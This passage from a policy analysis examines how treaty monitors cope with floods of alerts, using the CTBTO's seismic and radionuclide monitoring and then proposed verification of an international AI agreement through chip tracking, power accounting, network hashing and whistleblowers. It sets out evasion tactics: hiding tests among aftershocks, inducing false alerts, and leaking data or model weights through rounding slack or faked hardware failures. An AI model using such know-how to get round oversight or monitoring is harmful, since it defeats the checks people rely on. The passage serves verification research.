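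Most of the events the centre publishes are earthquakes. Graham and Le Bras count 666,465 published events from 2000 to 2020 in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*. Six of them were North Korean nuclear tests, a base rate of about 1 in 111,000. Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the system's record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. However, North Korea announced its tests, so they provide little evidence of how the centre would cope with an attempt to hide one.

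### Why unidentified tremors blocked a complete ban

American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks on a test ban in 1958. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet Union saw inspections as a chance to spy. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven.

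Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not results from seismology. Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock and the digging. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

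Under an annual quota of inspections, inspectors can follow up very few tremors. If a country has 100 unidentified tremors a year, seven inspections would cover 7% of them and three would cover 3%. A government that caused another 100 ambiguous tremors would halve either share. Better identification would raise the share, because tremors that seismologists can explain don't need inspections.

### From a station to the published bulletin

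The network's 50 primary seismic stations send data continuously, while 120 auxiliary ones send it on request. Software compares the strength of the signal over the last second or so with its average over roughly the last minute, and records a detection when the ratio exceeds a threshold. Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over an area. Small differences in when a wave reaches each sensor show which direction it came from and how fast it crossed the array.

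A second program then looks for detections that a single event could have caused at several stations. Each event it proposes goes on an automatic list and works as an alert, because an analyst has to check it.

| Product | Time after recording | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic list | 1 hour | Primary seismic and ocean stations |
| Second automatic list | 4 hours | Auxiliary seismic stations and infrasound |
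| Third automatic list | 6 hours | Data that arrived late |
| Reviewed bulletin | Target of 10 days | Analysts' corrections, rejections and additions |

These times come from CTBTO (2012). The CTBTO plans to cut the last of them to about two days once the treaty is in force. Another CTBTO description gives two, six and twelve hours for the automatic lists and four to six days for the bulletin. Results from the radioactivity stations typically arrive several days after the seismic signals.

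Analysts start from the third list. They delete false events, separate real ones that the software has merged, and correct the details. They then search the recordings for events that the software missed. Graham and Le Bras found that analysts had added 23% of the signals in the published bulletin and changed the arrival times of 47%.

To be published, an event needs signals from at least three primary stations and a total weight of at least 4.6. Kitov (2026), in *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake*, explains how the weights work. For the first wave to reach a station, the arrival time counts as 1.0, and an array's measurements of direction and speed count as 0.4 each. Later waves from the same event count for less. If two arrays measure all three for the first wave and a third station adds only an arrival time, the event just qualifies:

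(2 × 1.8) + 1.0 = 4.6

Analysts also keep a longer bulletin, which includes real events that are too poorly recorded to meet this standard.

### How often the software is wrong

Graham and Le Bras give error rates for both bulletins.

| | Longer bulletin | Published bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic events that analysts rejected | 43% | 50% |
| Final events that analysts added | 20% | 17% |

The 50% includes some real events that fell short of the standard for publication, so 43% is the better estimate of the false-alert share. Other counts by the centre's staff give a similar share. *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* (Qorbani, Wang and colleagues) reports 1.27 million automatic events and 945,000 confirmed ones between June 1999 and May 2023. If analysts added a fifth of the confirmed events, about 756,000 came from the automatic lists, so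 analysts rejected about 40% of the automatic events. *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also puts the share of missed events at about 20%.

A false-alert share of 43% is low compared with the shares at the security centres described earlier, mainly because any real earthquake counts as a correct alert. The analysts don't have to decide which events are nuclear tests. This probably helps them stay attentive, because they find a real event in more than half of the alerts. If they were looking only for tests, they would find six in 21 years and might start to miss them, as radiologists and baggage screeners do when targets are rare.

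The figures for missed events count only those that analysts eventually found. Bobrov, Coyne and colleagues (2012), in *International Data Centre*, estimated that the published bulletin missed between 50% and 70% of the events recoverable from the same data. They worked at the CTBTO and were promoting a new detection method, but a separate test also found many events missing. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) compared the analysts' longer bulletin with a much more complete regional catalogue. It reported that nearly everything in the bulletin was real, but that the bulletin contained only 9% of the events in the catalogue.

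Most of the missing events are very small. Graham and Le Bras estimate that the published bulletin is complete down to about magnitude 3.9. The six North Korean tests, which measured between 4.1 and 6.1, were all above that threshold, but a smaller or muffled explosion could fall below it.

### Why the centre doesn't list every small event

Villagrán, Mialle and Graham report in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* that the published bulletin has contained between 34,000 and 39,000 events in nearly every year since 2009, or roughly 100 a day. Qorbani and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the work exceeds the analysis unit's capacity, so the unit often brings in two outside helpers. New stations and better software have greatly increased the number of events to review, while the number of analysts has grown only slightly.

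Looking for smaller events would make this much worse, because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. Graham and Le Bras fitted the usual relationship to the centre's data, where N is the number of events of each magnitude m and A is a constant:

log₁₀ N = A − 1.33m

Lowering the minimum magnitude by 0.1 would therefore produce about 36% more events, and lowering it by 0.5 would produce 4.6 times as many. Kitov notes that the automatic list should not contain more events than the analysts can process. The rules about stations and weights thus limit the workload as well as the errors, and in exchange the centre accepts that it will miss some small events.

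### NET-VISA against the older software

The program that builds the automatic lists, Global Association, dates from the 1990s. It divides the Earth's surface into cells and tests which detections could have come from an event in each one. Engineers have to tune many settings by hand to resolve overlaps between the proposed events.

NET-VISA, which grew out of a 2009 workshop on machine learning, uses probabilities instead. It proposes events that could explain the detections, adjusts their positions and times, and scores each one by comparing the probability that the event happened and caused those detections with the probability that the detections were unrelated noise or echoes. Every week, it updates its model of how each station normally behaves, using the analysts' last 60 days of work.

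The centre compared the two programs on the same incoming data from July 2018 to July 2019. Global Association missed 30% of the events in the published bulletin, and NET-VISA missed 14%. These figures are based on a different rule for matching events, so they aren't comparable with the 17% above. The share of automatic events with no match in the bulletin was 56% for Global Association and 53% for NET-VISA.

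NET-VISA also produced about 16% more events in total. For every 100 events the older program listed, 56 of them unmatched, NET-VISA would list 116, with 61 unmatched. The analysts would gain about 11 publishable events for five extra unmatched ones. That is worthwhile under the centre's own rule for choosing settings, which weighted a missed event ten times as heavily as a false one, but it wouldn't reduce the number of alerts to check.

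In another trial, two analysts returned to three days of data that the centre had already reviewed. NET-VISA suggested 116 more events, and the analysts confirmed 42, six of which met the standard for publication. Since January 2018, all analysts have checked NET-VISA's extra suggestions after finishing the ordinary list. NET-VISA still hadn't replaced the older program when Ali and Alamneh examined bulletins up to the end of 2024 for *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*. They recommend building it into the automatic stage because analysts still add 17% to 21% of events by searching.

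North Korea's 2013 test suggests that NET-VISA's map of past earthquakes doesn't seriously hinder it from detecting explosions in places without earthquakes, which had been a concern. The event scored 821.5 overall, and its unusual location lowered its score by only about 13 points. The map is also fixed, so a state couldn't change it by setting off blasts for a few months. The weekly updates on station behaviour might be easier to manipulate, like a security filter that learns from dismissed alerts.

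A later research system, SIGVISA, works directly from the recorded waveforms instead of a list of detections. In the 2017 regional test, which included aftershocks of an earthquake at Wells, Nevada, it outperformed both Global Association and NET-VISA. At 51% precision, the same as the centre's automatic list, it found more of the events in the reference catalogue.

### Setting natural events aside

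After publishing the bulletin, the centre runs an automatic screening program that sets aside events that are clearly natural. The program doesn't consider events below magnitude 3.5. For larger ones it calculates up to three scores:

- **Depth.** An event far below any depth at which someone could place a bomb must be natural.
- **Type of wave.** Earthquakes usually produce stronger waves along the surface than explosions do, relative to the waves that travel through the Earth. North Korea's 2017 test measured 6.1 on the scale for waves through the Earth but only 4.9 on the scale for surface waves.
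- **Sound in the ocean.** Underwater microphones can help rule out an explosion at sea.

One positive score is enough to screen out an event. The centre calculates a fourth score, from waves recorded at shorter distances, but doesn't use it because member states' experts concluded that it might screen out a real explosion. For a year with 36,000 events, the table applies the percentages that Villagrán and colleagues expect.

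| Result | Share | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out as natural | 32% | 11,500 |
| Not considered (below magnitude 3.5) | 35% | 12,600 |
| Not enough data to calculate a score | 19% | 6,800 |
| Scored, but not screened out | 14% | 5,000 |

Screening therefore leaves nearly 12,000 events a year of magnitude 3.5 or more that it can't rule out. Most are presumably earthquakes that were too small or too poorly recorded to rule out, so being left in doesn't make an event suspicious. The program screens out about 45% of events just above the cut-off and 95% of the largest.

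Screening comes after the analysts' review, so it can't protect the analysts from a flood. It only shortens the list for governments, and few seem to use the shorter list. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 subscriptions to the full bulletin and 15 to the screened one, and note that the centre's courses for national experts don't teach screening.

The centre gives its data and bulletins to member states and leaves them to make what the CTBTO calls the "final assessment" of whether an event was a nuclear test. A finding that a country had tested a bomb would amount to an accusation, and governments differ on how much doubt they will accept. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that measurements limit the reasonable answers but can't settle what counts as adequate proof.

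This arrangement gives some protection against flooding. A government worried about one country can have its own seismologists examine the raw data and satellite images from that region while the analysts in Vienna work through a backlog from elsewhere, but countries without such experts have to wait for Vienna's analysis. Once the treaty is in force, any member will be able to request an inspection. Each inspection could involve up to 40 inspectors and last up to 130 days, so inspectors could visit very few of the events that screening leaves unexplained.

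### Earthquakes that flood the centre

Large earthquakes regularly test the centre's capacity. The UN Information Service (2005) reported that 78 stations recorded the Sumatra earthquake of 26 December 2004, and that the first automatic list came out about two hours later, in line with practice at the time. CTBTO (2022) counts 1,054 aftershocks in the reviewed bulletins for 26 and 27 December, in a year when the average was about 70 events of all kinds a day. Kitov writes that the number of automatic events and signals made analysts' review impossible. The analysts evidently completed part of it, but about 20 years later Villagrán and colleagues still list some of the aftershocks as awaiting analysis.

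After the Tohoku earthquake in Japan in March 2011, the centre detected about 10,000 aftershocks in three months, enough to roughly double its usual workload. Its staff, who didn't work around the clock, also had to deal with 1,600 samples affected by radioactivity from the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant. More than 400 of these contained several man-made radioactive substances, which would normally call for close attention. The CTBTO sent only some of them for further analysis, to avoid bottlenecks at its laboratories and at the weather centres that trace where particles came from.

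A flood also affects the software. In the first six hours of 30 July 2025, just after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka in eastern Russia, the published bulletin contained 278 events from that area alone. The usual six-hour total for the whole world is about 25. *Effects of stochastic and natural seismic noise* (Kitov, 2026) found that analysts had added 82 of the 278 (29%) themselves, compared with about 17% normally. Kitov thinks the automatic system had probably reached its limit. Many more aftershocks went undetected because the ground was already shaking and the software accepts only so many detections from each station.

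Some of the events missed in such periods are large. Bobrov and colleagues re-examined the aftershocks of another Sumatra earthquake, in April 2012. The bulletin had missed five events from the first 24 hours that all seven stations in their study had recorded. The largest was magnitude 4.95, bigger than four of North Korea's six tests. They called this unacceptable for nuclear monitoring and warned that one could "easily design an evasion scenario" around it.

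### Matching aftershocks to known events

Bobrov and colleagues found the missing events by waveform cross-correlation, which looks for signals with the same shape as a known one. Two earthquakes close together produce similar recordings at the same station. A program takes a few seconds of a known event's recording, slides it along the continuous data and calculates the similarity at each point:

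similarity = Σ(v × w) ÷ √(Σv² × Σw²)

Here v and w are the two recordings, and each sum runs over all the samples. Identical shapes give 1 and unrelated noise averages close to 0. With many sensors in an array, a value of only about 0.2 can reveal a signal too weak to see by eye.

The program used 16 known aftershocks as templates and proposed 4,924 events over 44 days, 2,763 of which matched nothing in the published bulletin. The analysts were too busy to check them all, so they reviewed a random sample of about a tenth, along with the events recorded by the most stations. Earlier trials suggest that many such proposed events are real. For an earthquake in China, analysts confirmed 36 of the 45 new events they checked. *Comprehensive recovery of a weak aftershock sequence in the North Atlantic* (2017) reports that analysts added 26 events to a sequence of 38.

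Cross correlation finds more events than analysts can check, so it could easily add to a flood, but it also identifies where most of the signals came from. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) found that it could discard 99.9% of incoming signals as irrelevant to the area under study. Bobrov and colleagues expected it to cut the analysts' workload by at least half, because it would propose fewer and more accurate events than the existing lists contained.

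A flood of signals can produce false events when the templates don't cover its source. In a 2026 experiment, Kitov processed recordings of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake using only templates from Kamchatka, and the strong signals produced many false events near Kamchatka. When he added templates from the Tohoku area, all the false events disappeared because the new templates matched the signals better. A monitor could use the same approach against repeated mining blasts. Once the program has attributed most signals to a known mine or fault, an explosion with a different waveform should be easier to notice.

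### Whether a state could flood it on purpose

The easiest plan would be for a state to prepare a secret test and set it off during the first day of a large aftershock sequence, when the software and the analysts are both overloaded. But nobody can predict when a suitable earthquake will come, and satellites or informants might reveal the preparations while the bomb sat underground. The explosion would be best hidden among the aftershocks, which is possible only for states with an active fault on their territory. An explosion elsewhere would appear on the event list at a different location from the aftershocks, although the distant earthquake could still hide weak signals and delay the analysts.

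Staging a comparable flood would be extremely conspicuous. To match the Kamchatka aftershocks, a state would need about 250 explosions in six hours, or one every 86 seconds, each strong enough for several distant stations to record it. A state can't fake the origin of an explosion the way Stick could put a false source address on each packet. Stations in other countries would trace the blasts to its territory, though the locations might be rough. CTBTO (2006) reported that about 20% of the events its analysts had reviewed had an uncertainty area of more than 10,000 square kilometres.

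A state could also flood the system with mine blasts, which would be slower but less suspicious. Graham and Le Bras found that most events recorded by both infrasound and seismic stations are below magnitude 3.5 and that the majority come from mines. The screening program ignores events this small, but only after analysts have spent time on them. Qorbani and colleagues say infrasound is especially demanding to analyse. The unit is already short of staff, and an extra 20 blasts a day that met the standard for publication would increase its load by about a fifth. This would cost the state little if its mines needed the blasts anyway. However, repeated blasts at one mine tend to look alike, so matching could group them, and analysts would still notice an explosion much larger than the rest.

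A country that hosts monitoring stations might try to insert false signals into their data instead of setting off explosions. At one array, a false first wave can contribute at most 1.8 of the 4.6 points an event needs. False later waves could add more, but the signals would still have to agree with those from at least two other primary stations. A host with several stations would have a better chance. Thousands of false detections from one station might also match noise at other stations and create false entries on the automatic list, which has looser rules. But analysts would see the same station in all of these entries and could exclude it. The host could more simply switch off its station during a test or mask the signals with noise, though this is closer to evasion than to flooding. The CTBTO monitors the condition of its stations, so a failure that coincided with a suspicious tremor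 would attract attention.

The radioactivity network may be easier to confuse. Radioactive xenon leaking from an underground test is strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, but factories that make medical isotopes also release it and are the largest source of background xenon. The CTBTO expects more of these factories to open and cause more irrelevant detections. The isotope xenon-135 helps distinguish factory emissions from those of a test, but the network's coverage of it was poor in 2011. A state with a factory near its test site would have an innocent explanation for every detection, and could release extra xenon to make detections routine.

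Most of these methods would delay a discovery more than prevent it. The centre stores its recordings, so analysts can return to them after a flood, whereas a bank may have only hours to stop a transfer. Bobrov and colleagues found the missed events of April 2012 this way within about seven months. After a delay that long, some of the evidence on the ground would be gone, because inspectors would look for radioactive gases and small aftershocks around the explosion site, and both fade with time. A flood that delayed a request for an inspection by a few months could leave governments with a suspicious seismic signal and little chance of proving that the explosion was nuclear.

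## Proposed monitors for an agreement on AI

No international agreement on AI has a monitor yet. Researchers have proposed several designs, but nobody has built a complete one or tried to flood one. Any claim about how such a monitor would perform under flooding is therefore inferred from the designs and from what happened to other detectors.

Most of the proposals deal with the largest AI projects, which use thousands of specialised chips for months. A government might want to check that another country's developers test a powerful model before releasing it, or that nobody trains a model above an agreed size. Chips in such numbers fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, so they are easier to track than data or algorithms. But developers closely guard the models and code running on them, so monitoring usually has to rely on what can be observed from outside.

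### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of verification. Security features inside AI chips would log what the chips compute, taps on network cables would copy some of the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

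Each layer is meant to reveal a violation by itself, so a violator would have to evade all six. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them, but think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly quickly.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, catalogue dozens of methods and estimate how long each would take to develop. They point out that access can often replace technology. If the host government lets inspectors enter a data centre and read its code, they need few new devices.

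To protect secrets, a technical test might report only whether a site complies. False alerts would then be harder to deal with, because an inspector would have almost nothing to check. In the experiments on people, false alerts seemed most harmful when staff had no quick way to check them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could let a test reveal more when a result is ambiguous, but even a few kilobytes might leak an algorithm.

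### Satellite images

The most detailed plan for combining satellites, software and human review is for monitoring nuclear weapons. Morić and Korda proposed it in *Inspections without Inspectors* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, was due to expire in February 2026 and Russia opposed further on-site inspections.

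In one proposal, radar satellites watch air bases in all weather, and software detects, classifies and counts the bombers. When the sky is clear, the system points a sharper camera at the base to read codes painted on the aircraft. Remote inspectors then compare the codes with the owner's declarations.

Satellite radar would also monitor the bunkers where warheads are stored. The radar signals from two satellite passes match closely if nothing has disturbed the ground in between, but vehicle tracks make them differ. Software would check for such changes and alert the inspectors to unusual activity.

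Morić and Korda give no false-alert rates, but some of their measures would make false alerts rarer or discourage states from causing them. They suggest laying metal chains across the access roads, because wind can't move them but a lorry would. The agreement would also ban undeclared large-vehicle traffic at these sites, so a state that drove lorries over the chains to induce alerts would break the agreement each time.

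A satellite might raise an alert when it photographs a new building with a heavy power supply and large cooling units, but Scher and Thiergart warn that images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI. They may not even distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings. Ordinary construction would therefore produce many false alerts. A government could add more by approving factories and warehouses with similar features, since an agreement on AI could hardly ban large buildings, though dummy sites cost money.

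Following up on a flagged building would mean checking permits, power contracts and equipment orders, and then perhaps visiting. An inspector who finds a cold store full of food can rule the building out until somebody refits it, so anyone trying to flood the system with false alarms would need a steady supply of new buildings.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, partly because a state could put a data centre underground or underwater. Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips, starting at the few factories that make them. An alert would mean that a chip was missing from its declared location. The holder could trigger an alert by moving some chips without reporting it, and inspectors would have to recount them.

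### Power use

Sensors on the power supply can show how long a data centre's chips have been running. The verifier then compares this with the work the operator has declared, a method called compute accounting:

hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed efficiency)

Unexplained hours of chip use trigger an alert, because the operator may have spent them on a secret project. These hours are hard to identify because chips run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the task, the hardware and the software.

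In an invented example, 10,000 chips run for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours. The verifier assumes 50% efficiency, but the operator's software reaches only 40%, so the declared work accounts for 8 million chip-hours and leaves 2 million unexplained. A cheat who ran the chips at 50% and secretly used a fifth of them for undeclared work would leave the same gap. If the verifier assumed 40% instead, the gap would disappear for both the honest operator and the cheat.

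Baker and colleagues discuss false alarms that arise when honest operators are less efficient than the verifier assumes. They suggest that the verifier should assume an efficiency that operators can reach in practice, and that it could help honest operators reach it. They don't estimate how often false alarms would still occur, or discuss operators who cause them deliberately.

An operator could do so by running inefficient software. In the example, this would waste a fifth of the computing time on very expensive chips, so each induced alert would cost far more than sending one of Stick's packets. Wasting time on older chips with little other use would cost less.

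To follow up, the verifier could rerun parts of the declared work on a computer both sides trust and check that the results match. Inspectors might also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

### Network records

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a data centre. A gateway on each cable computes a hash of the data, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation and checks the result.

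An alert would therefore arise mainly when an operator failed one of these challenges. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier challenges k of them, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of the records. The verifier decides how many records to check, so an operator can't create a backlog by sending more data.

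More data can still dilute the false records. If honest traffic doubled, the false share would fall to 0.05% and the chance of detection to 80%. To cut the chance of detection to 10%, the operator would need about 30 times as much traffic, all of it real enough to survive a challenge. A fast-growing AI service might reach that volume anyway, so the verifier would have to raise the number of challenges as traffic grew.

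Rerunning a computation can also give a slightly different answer, because chips round numbers differently. The verifier has to accept some differences or honest operators will fail, but if it accepts too many, an operator can hide secret data in them. The main text of the proposal gives no estimate of how often an honest operator would fail a challenge.

It does cite a method with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, which limits hidden data to about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). If that rate applies to each token, rerunning a million legitimate tokens would wrongly flag about 100, so a single mismatch could not be enough to raise an alert. Even with this method, a data centre with 200,000 chips could in the worst case leak an entire large model in under three days.

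Software that gives the same answer every time would reduce false alerts and leave less room for hiding data. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released such software for a large commercial model.

Hardware failures are another innocent cause of suspicious records. Based on published figures from Meta, a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected failures a day, and an operator could fake more. Investigating each one would soon overwhelm any team. But a faked failure can carry only about 13 bits of secret information, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest looking only for unusual failure rates. If necessary, the gateway could add fake failures of its own to obscure any hidden message.

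### Workload classification

A verifier could also use power and network readings to judge what the chips are doing, such as training a new model or answering customers' questions. This method is easy to evade on its own. Scher and Thiergart think a state could make training look like ordinary use by slowing it perhaps 20%.

One proposal is to give an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector confirms that the data centre is running approved software and records the typical sensor readings. After that, the verifier needs only the sensors. If the readings later differ significantly from the recorded pattern, the inspector can read the code again.

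Any major software update could therefore raise an alert. An operator could release updates constantly, with a plausible commercial reason for each, and make the inspector return every time. This is probably the easiest way to flood any of the proposed monitors, and the follow-up inspections are among the most intrusive. The verifier might respond by accepting a wider range of readings, but that would make violations easier to hide. Baker and colleagues consider workload classification useful but too coarse to verify most rules without other methods.

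Another option is to make the forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Answering text questions needs little communication between groups, but training a large model in the usual way needs a lot.

Cameras and inspections would confirm that nobody had changed the cables, so the monitor would raise alerts for signs of tampering rather than for unusual computing. Few innocent activities look like tampering, and an operator that faked it would draw inspectors to the equipment it had agreed not to touch. However, the limits on communication might also prevent legitimate work with images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could get around them.

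### Human reports

Whistleblowers could report a secret data centre, a false declaration or an attempt to disable a sensor. In Baker and colleagues' design, staff regularly visit a building that the verifier controls, where they can make a report. Every visit is the same length, so the employer can't tell who reported something.

They recognise that financial rewards could tempt people to invent allegations, so they suggest paying only for reports the verifier can confirm independently. That should discourage people who lie for money, but not employees whose government has told them to lie. Google's paper on its first Gemini model lists 1,254 contributors, so a large AI project could include a few hundred loyal employees. If each described a different suspicious project, the verifier would have to compare their accounts with the declarations, interview colleagues and perhaps visit the sites.

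However, everyone who takes part in such a scheme could reveal it. If 200 employees had orders to file false reports and each had a 1% chance of telling the verifier, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would. A government could reduce this risk by using only a few trusted people, but they would produce fewer reports.

A state could also pass misleading intelligence about a rival's data centres through several channels and keep inspectors busy in another country. Baker and colleagues note that other countries would struggle to verify what intelligence agencies find.

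### A worked example

An invented example shows how much damage a flood could do. Suppose an agreement covers 12,000 sites, 3 of which are in violation. In a year, the detector raises an alert for 90% of the violators and 1% of the compliant sites. Inspectors can follow up 150 alerts a year, chosen at random, and a follow-up always gives the right answer. If there are more than 150 alerts, the average result is:

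violators found = real alerts × 150 ÷ all alerts

| Situation | Alerts to follow up | Violators found on average |
|---|---|---|
| No flooding | 123 | 2.7 |
| 600 induced alerts | 723 | 0.56 |
| 600 induced alerts and a stricter threshold | 614 | 0.44 |
| 600 induced alerts and a second check that removes 90% of them | 75 | 2.6 |
| 600 induced alerts, 80% of which pass the second check | 495 | 0.78 |

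Without flooding, about one alert in 45 is real, and the inspectors can check them all, plus up to 27 induced alerts. Beyond that, each additional alert reduces their chance of reaching a real one, and about 177 induced alerts would halve the number of violators they find.

With 600 induced alerts, the inspectors have a 21% chance of reaching any particular alert. Their chance of finding at least one of the three violators drops from 99.9% to about 46%. That is still a considerable risk for a government that wants to keep a violation secret, and the government would face it again every year the violation continued. The flood would be more useful for hiding a violation that takes only a few months.

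The stricter threshold in the table detects 60% of violators and raises false alerts for only 0.1% of compliant sites. It cuts accidental false alerts from 120 to 12, but all 600 induced alerts remain if they still exceed the threshold. In that case, the chance of reaching each alert rises only from 21% to 24%, while a third of the real alerts disappear. The monitor therefore finds fewer violators than it would have with the original threshold.

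### When a second check is really independent

The second check in the table removes 90% of false and induced alerts and keeps 95% of real ones. That leaves 75 alerts, few enough for the inspectors to follow up on all of them. This is by far the most effective remedy in the example, but it works only if the flooder can't easily fool the check.

| Share of induced alerts that pass the second check | Alerts left | Violators found on average |
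|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 2.6 |
| 23% | about 150 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 315 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 495 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 615 | 0.63 |

The check provides its maximum benefit as long as no more than about 23% of the induced alerts pass it. Above that share, inspectors have more alerts than they can handle, and the benefit falls quickly.

A check that is independent of accidental errors may not be independent of deliberate ones. A faulty power meter has no effect on the network records, so comparing the two would clear up many accidental alerts. But an operator who deliberately runs strange software can affect both, and honest employees might report it too. Three of the six layers would then seem to confirm one another when all three were reacting to the same deception. The case in which 80% of induced alerts pass is therefore quite plausible if the second check uses another sensor at the same site.

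Evidence from outside the site is better than evidence from inside it. The chip manufacturer's records could show how many chips the operator bought, and another country's satellite could measure the heat coming from the building. Either source could be misleading, since the manufacturer may be in the same country as the operator and a state can heat an empty building, but faking several such sources would be harder than faking one.

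Rerunning declared work should also remove many induced alerts, because the operator of a compliant site can normally clear an alert by handing over accurate records. A flooder would have to withhold or spoil those records to keep the alert open. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. In the example, a state that kept 480 induced alerts open this way would commit 480 procedural violations to hide three serious ones.

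That should deter a state that wants to appear compliant. Morić and Korda argue that refusing to cooperate or clarify is a better sign of non-compliance than anything inspections usually find. But a state could blame technical faults for the lost records, especially in the first years, when such faults would be common. A state may also accept the diplomatic consequences, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

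A second check has limited capacity too. If the trusted computer could rerun work for only 300 alerts a year, it would check fewer than half of the 723 alerts in the example, and the inspectors would find about 1.1 violators instead of 2.6. The parties could raise this limit more easily than the number of inspectors, because they can buy more chips, but both sides would have to trust the larger computer.

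### Whether the monitor could trace a flood

An AI monitor might withstand flooding, mainly because it would cover a limited number of known sites, each with an owner. It is also hard to fake which country a data centre is in.

A state that owned 2,000 of the 12,000 sites, including the three violators, would normally have about 20 false alerts a year. If it induced 600 more, nobody would mistake the total for chance. If it induced only ten, the total might pass for an unlucky year, but the monitor would then have 133 alerts altogether and could check every one, so the extra alerts would not hide the violations.

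Morić and Korda make a similar argument about nuclear forces. A state could load a missile and call it maintenance, but doing this unusually often would suggest cheating. They expect verification to rely more on inconsistencies that build up over time than on catching a single deception.

Grouping related alerts would also help. If 600 alerts followed the same software update, inspectors could study the update at a few sites and work out how it should affect the readings. They could then concentrate on sites where the update didn't fully explain the readings.

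The comparison requires a record of the normal rate of false alerts, which a new monitor would not have. A state could say that its sites raised more alerts because its chips were older or its climate was hotter, and this might be true. A violator could also install the same update at its three secret projects. Their alerts would then look like all the others, and dismissing the whole group would dismiss the real alerts too.

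Knowing which state caused the flood doesn't show inspectors which sites are in violation. If they used all 150 follow-ups on the suspicious state, they would find only 0.65 violators on average, compared with 0.56 if they chose from all countries. Tracing the flood to a state mainly helps if other governments are willing to act against that state without proof about a particular site.

Tracing a flood of alerts to the state behind it works best when the alerts come from that state's own sites. A state that spread false reports about its rivals, or hacked their sensors, would occupy the same inspectors while drawing suspicion away from itself. Tamper-resistant sensors would be harder to hack, but no technical measure can stop a government from making allegations.

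Tracing should rule out the crudest floods and make large ones politically risky. It would not protect an agreement whose members are reluctant to confront one another, or one whose inspectors already have more work than they can do. The nuclear test-ban centre has been overloaded in this way for years, even though nobody has flooded it.

### Which stage would fill up first

Recording equipment would probably not fail first, because a hash is short however much data it represents, and the operator, not the verifier, has to store the original data. Software could also sort alerts from 12,000 sites very quickly, judging by the speed of programs that already rank security alerts.

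Site visits would probably reach their limit first. New START allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, so the 150 follow-ups in the example would be a generous allowance if each one required a visit. In nuclear arms control, the host country's representatives escort inspectors throughout a visit, so each additional visit requires more staff on both sides. A monitor can copy its software overnight, but it needs months or years to train inspectors, and the host has to agree to let them in.

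Governments could have even less capacity to settle disputes than inspectors have to make visits. Suppose one in ten follow-up visits to compliant sites fails to settle the matter. Without flooding, governments would face about 12 disputes a year. A flood of ordinary false alerts would raise this only to about 15, because the inspectors can't make more than 150 visits. But if the flooder designed its alerts so that half of them remained ambiguous even after a visit, there would be about 65 disputes. Governments could easily overlook a few really suspicious cases among them, or might stop taking disputes seriously.

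Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier with an ambiguous finding first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and demand more intrusive checks only if doubts remain. A permanent commission of experts from the member states could settle many questions without involving senior politicians.

This approach should hold up fairly well in a flood of alerts, since asking a question takes the verifier much less work than a visit, and the operator has to write the answer. Closer investigations would also inconvenience the operator. Baker and colleagues expect this to encourage honest operators to avoid causing false alerts, and it should discourage some dishonest ones too. Software could help the verifier read the answers, but an operator using a language model might send thousands of pages in reply to every question.

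They also suggest imposing partial penalties for ambiguous findings, or full penalties with some probability, so that a state can't assemble a serious violation from many ambiguous ones. This comes close to penalising a flood directly, because a state with 300 unresolved alerts would face penalties even if nobody could prove that any of them was a violation. But it would also punish honest states with unreliable equipment, and give rivals a reason to trigger alerts at those states' sites.

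In an emergency, the verifier could demand that an operator switch off its chips during an investigation. A flood of alerts is useful mainly because it buys time, which would be worth much less if the suspected project had to stop. But a pause could be extremely expensive for a company with customers, so governments would probably hesitate to demand one at hundreds of sites when only three were breaking the rules.

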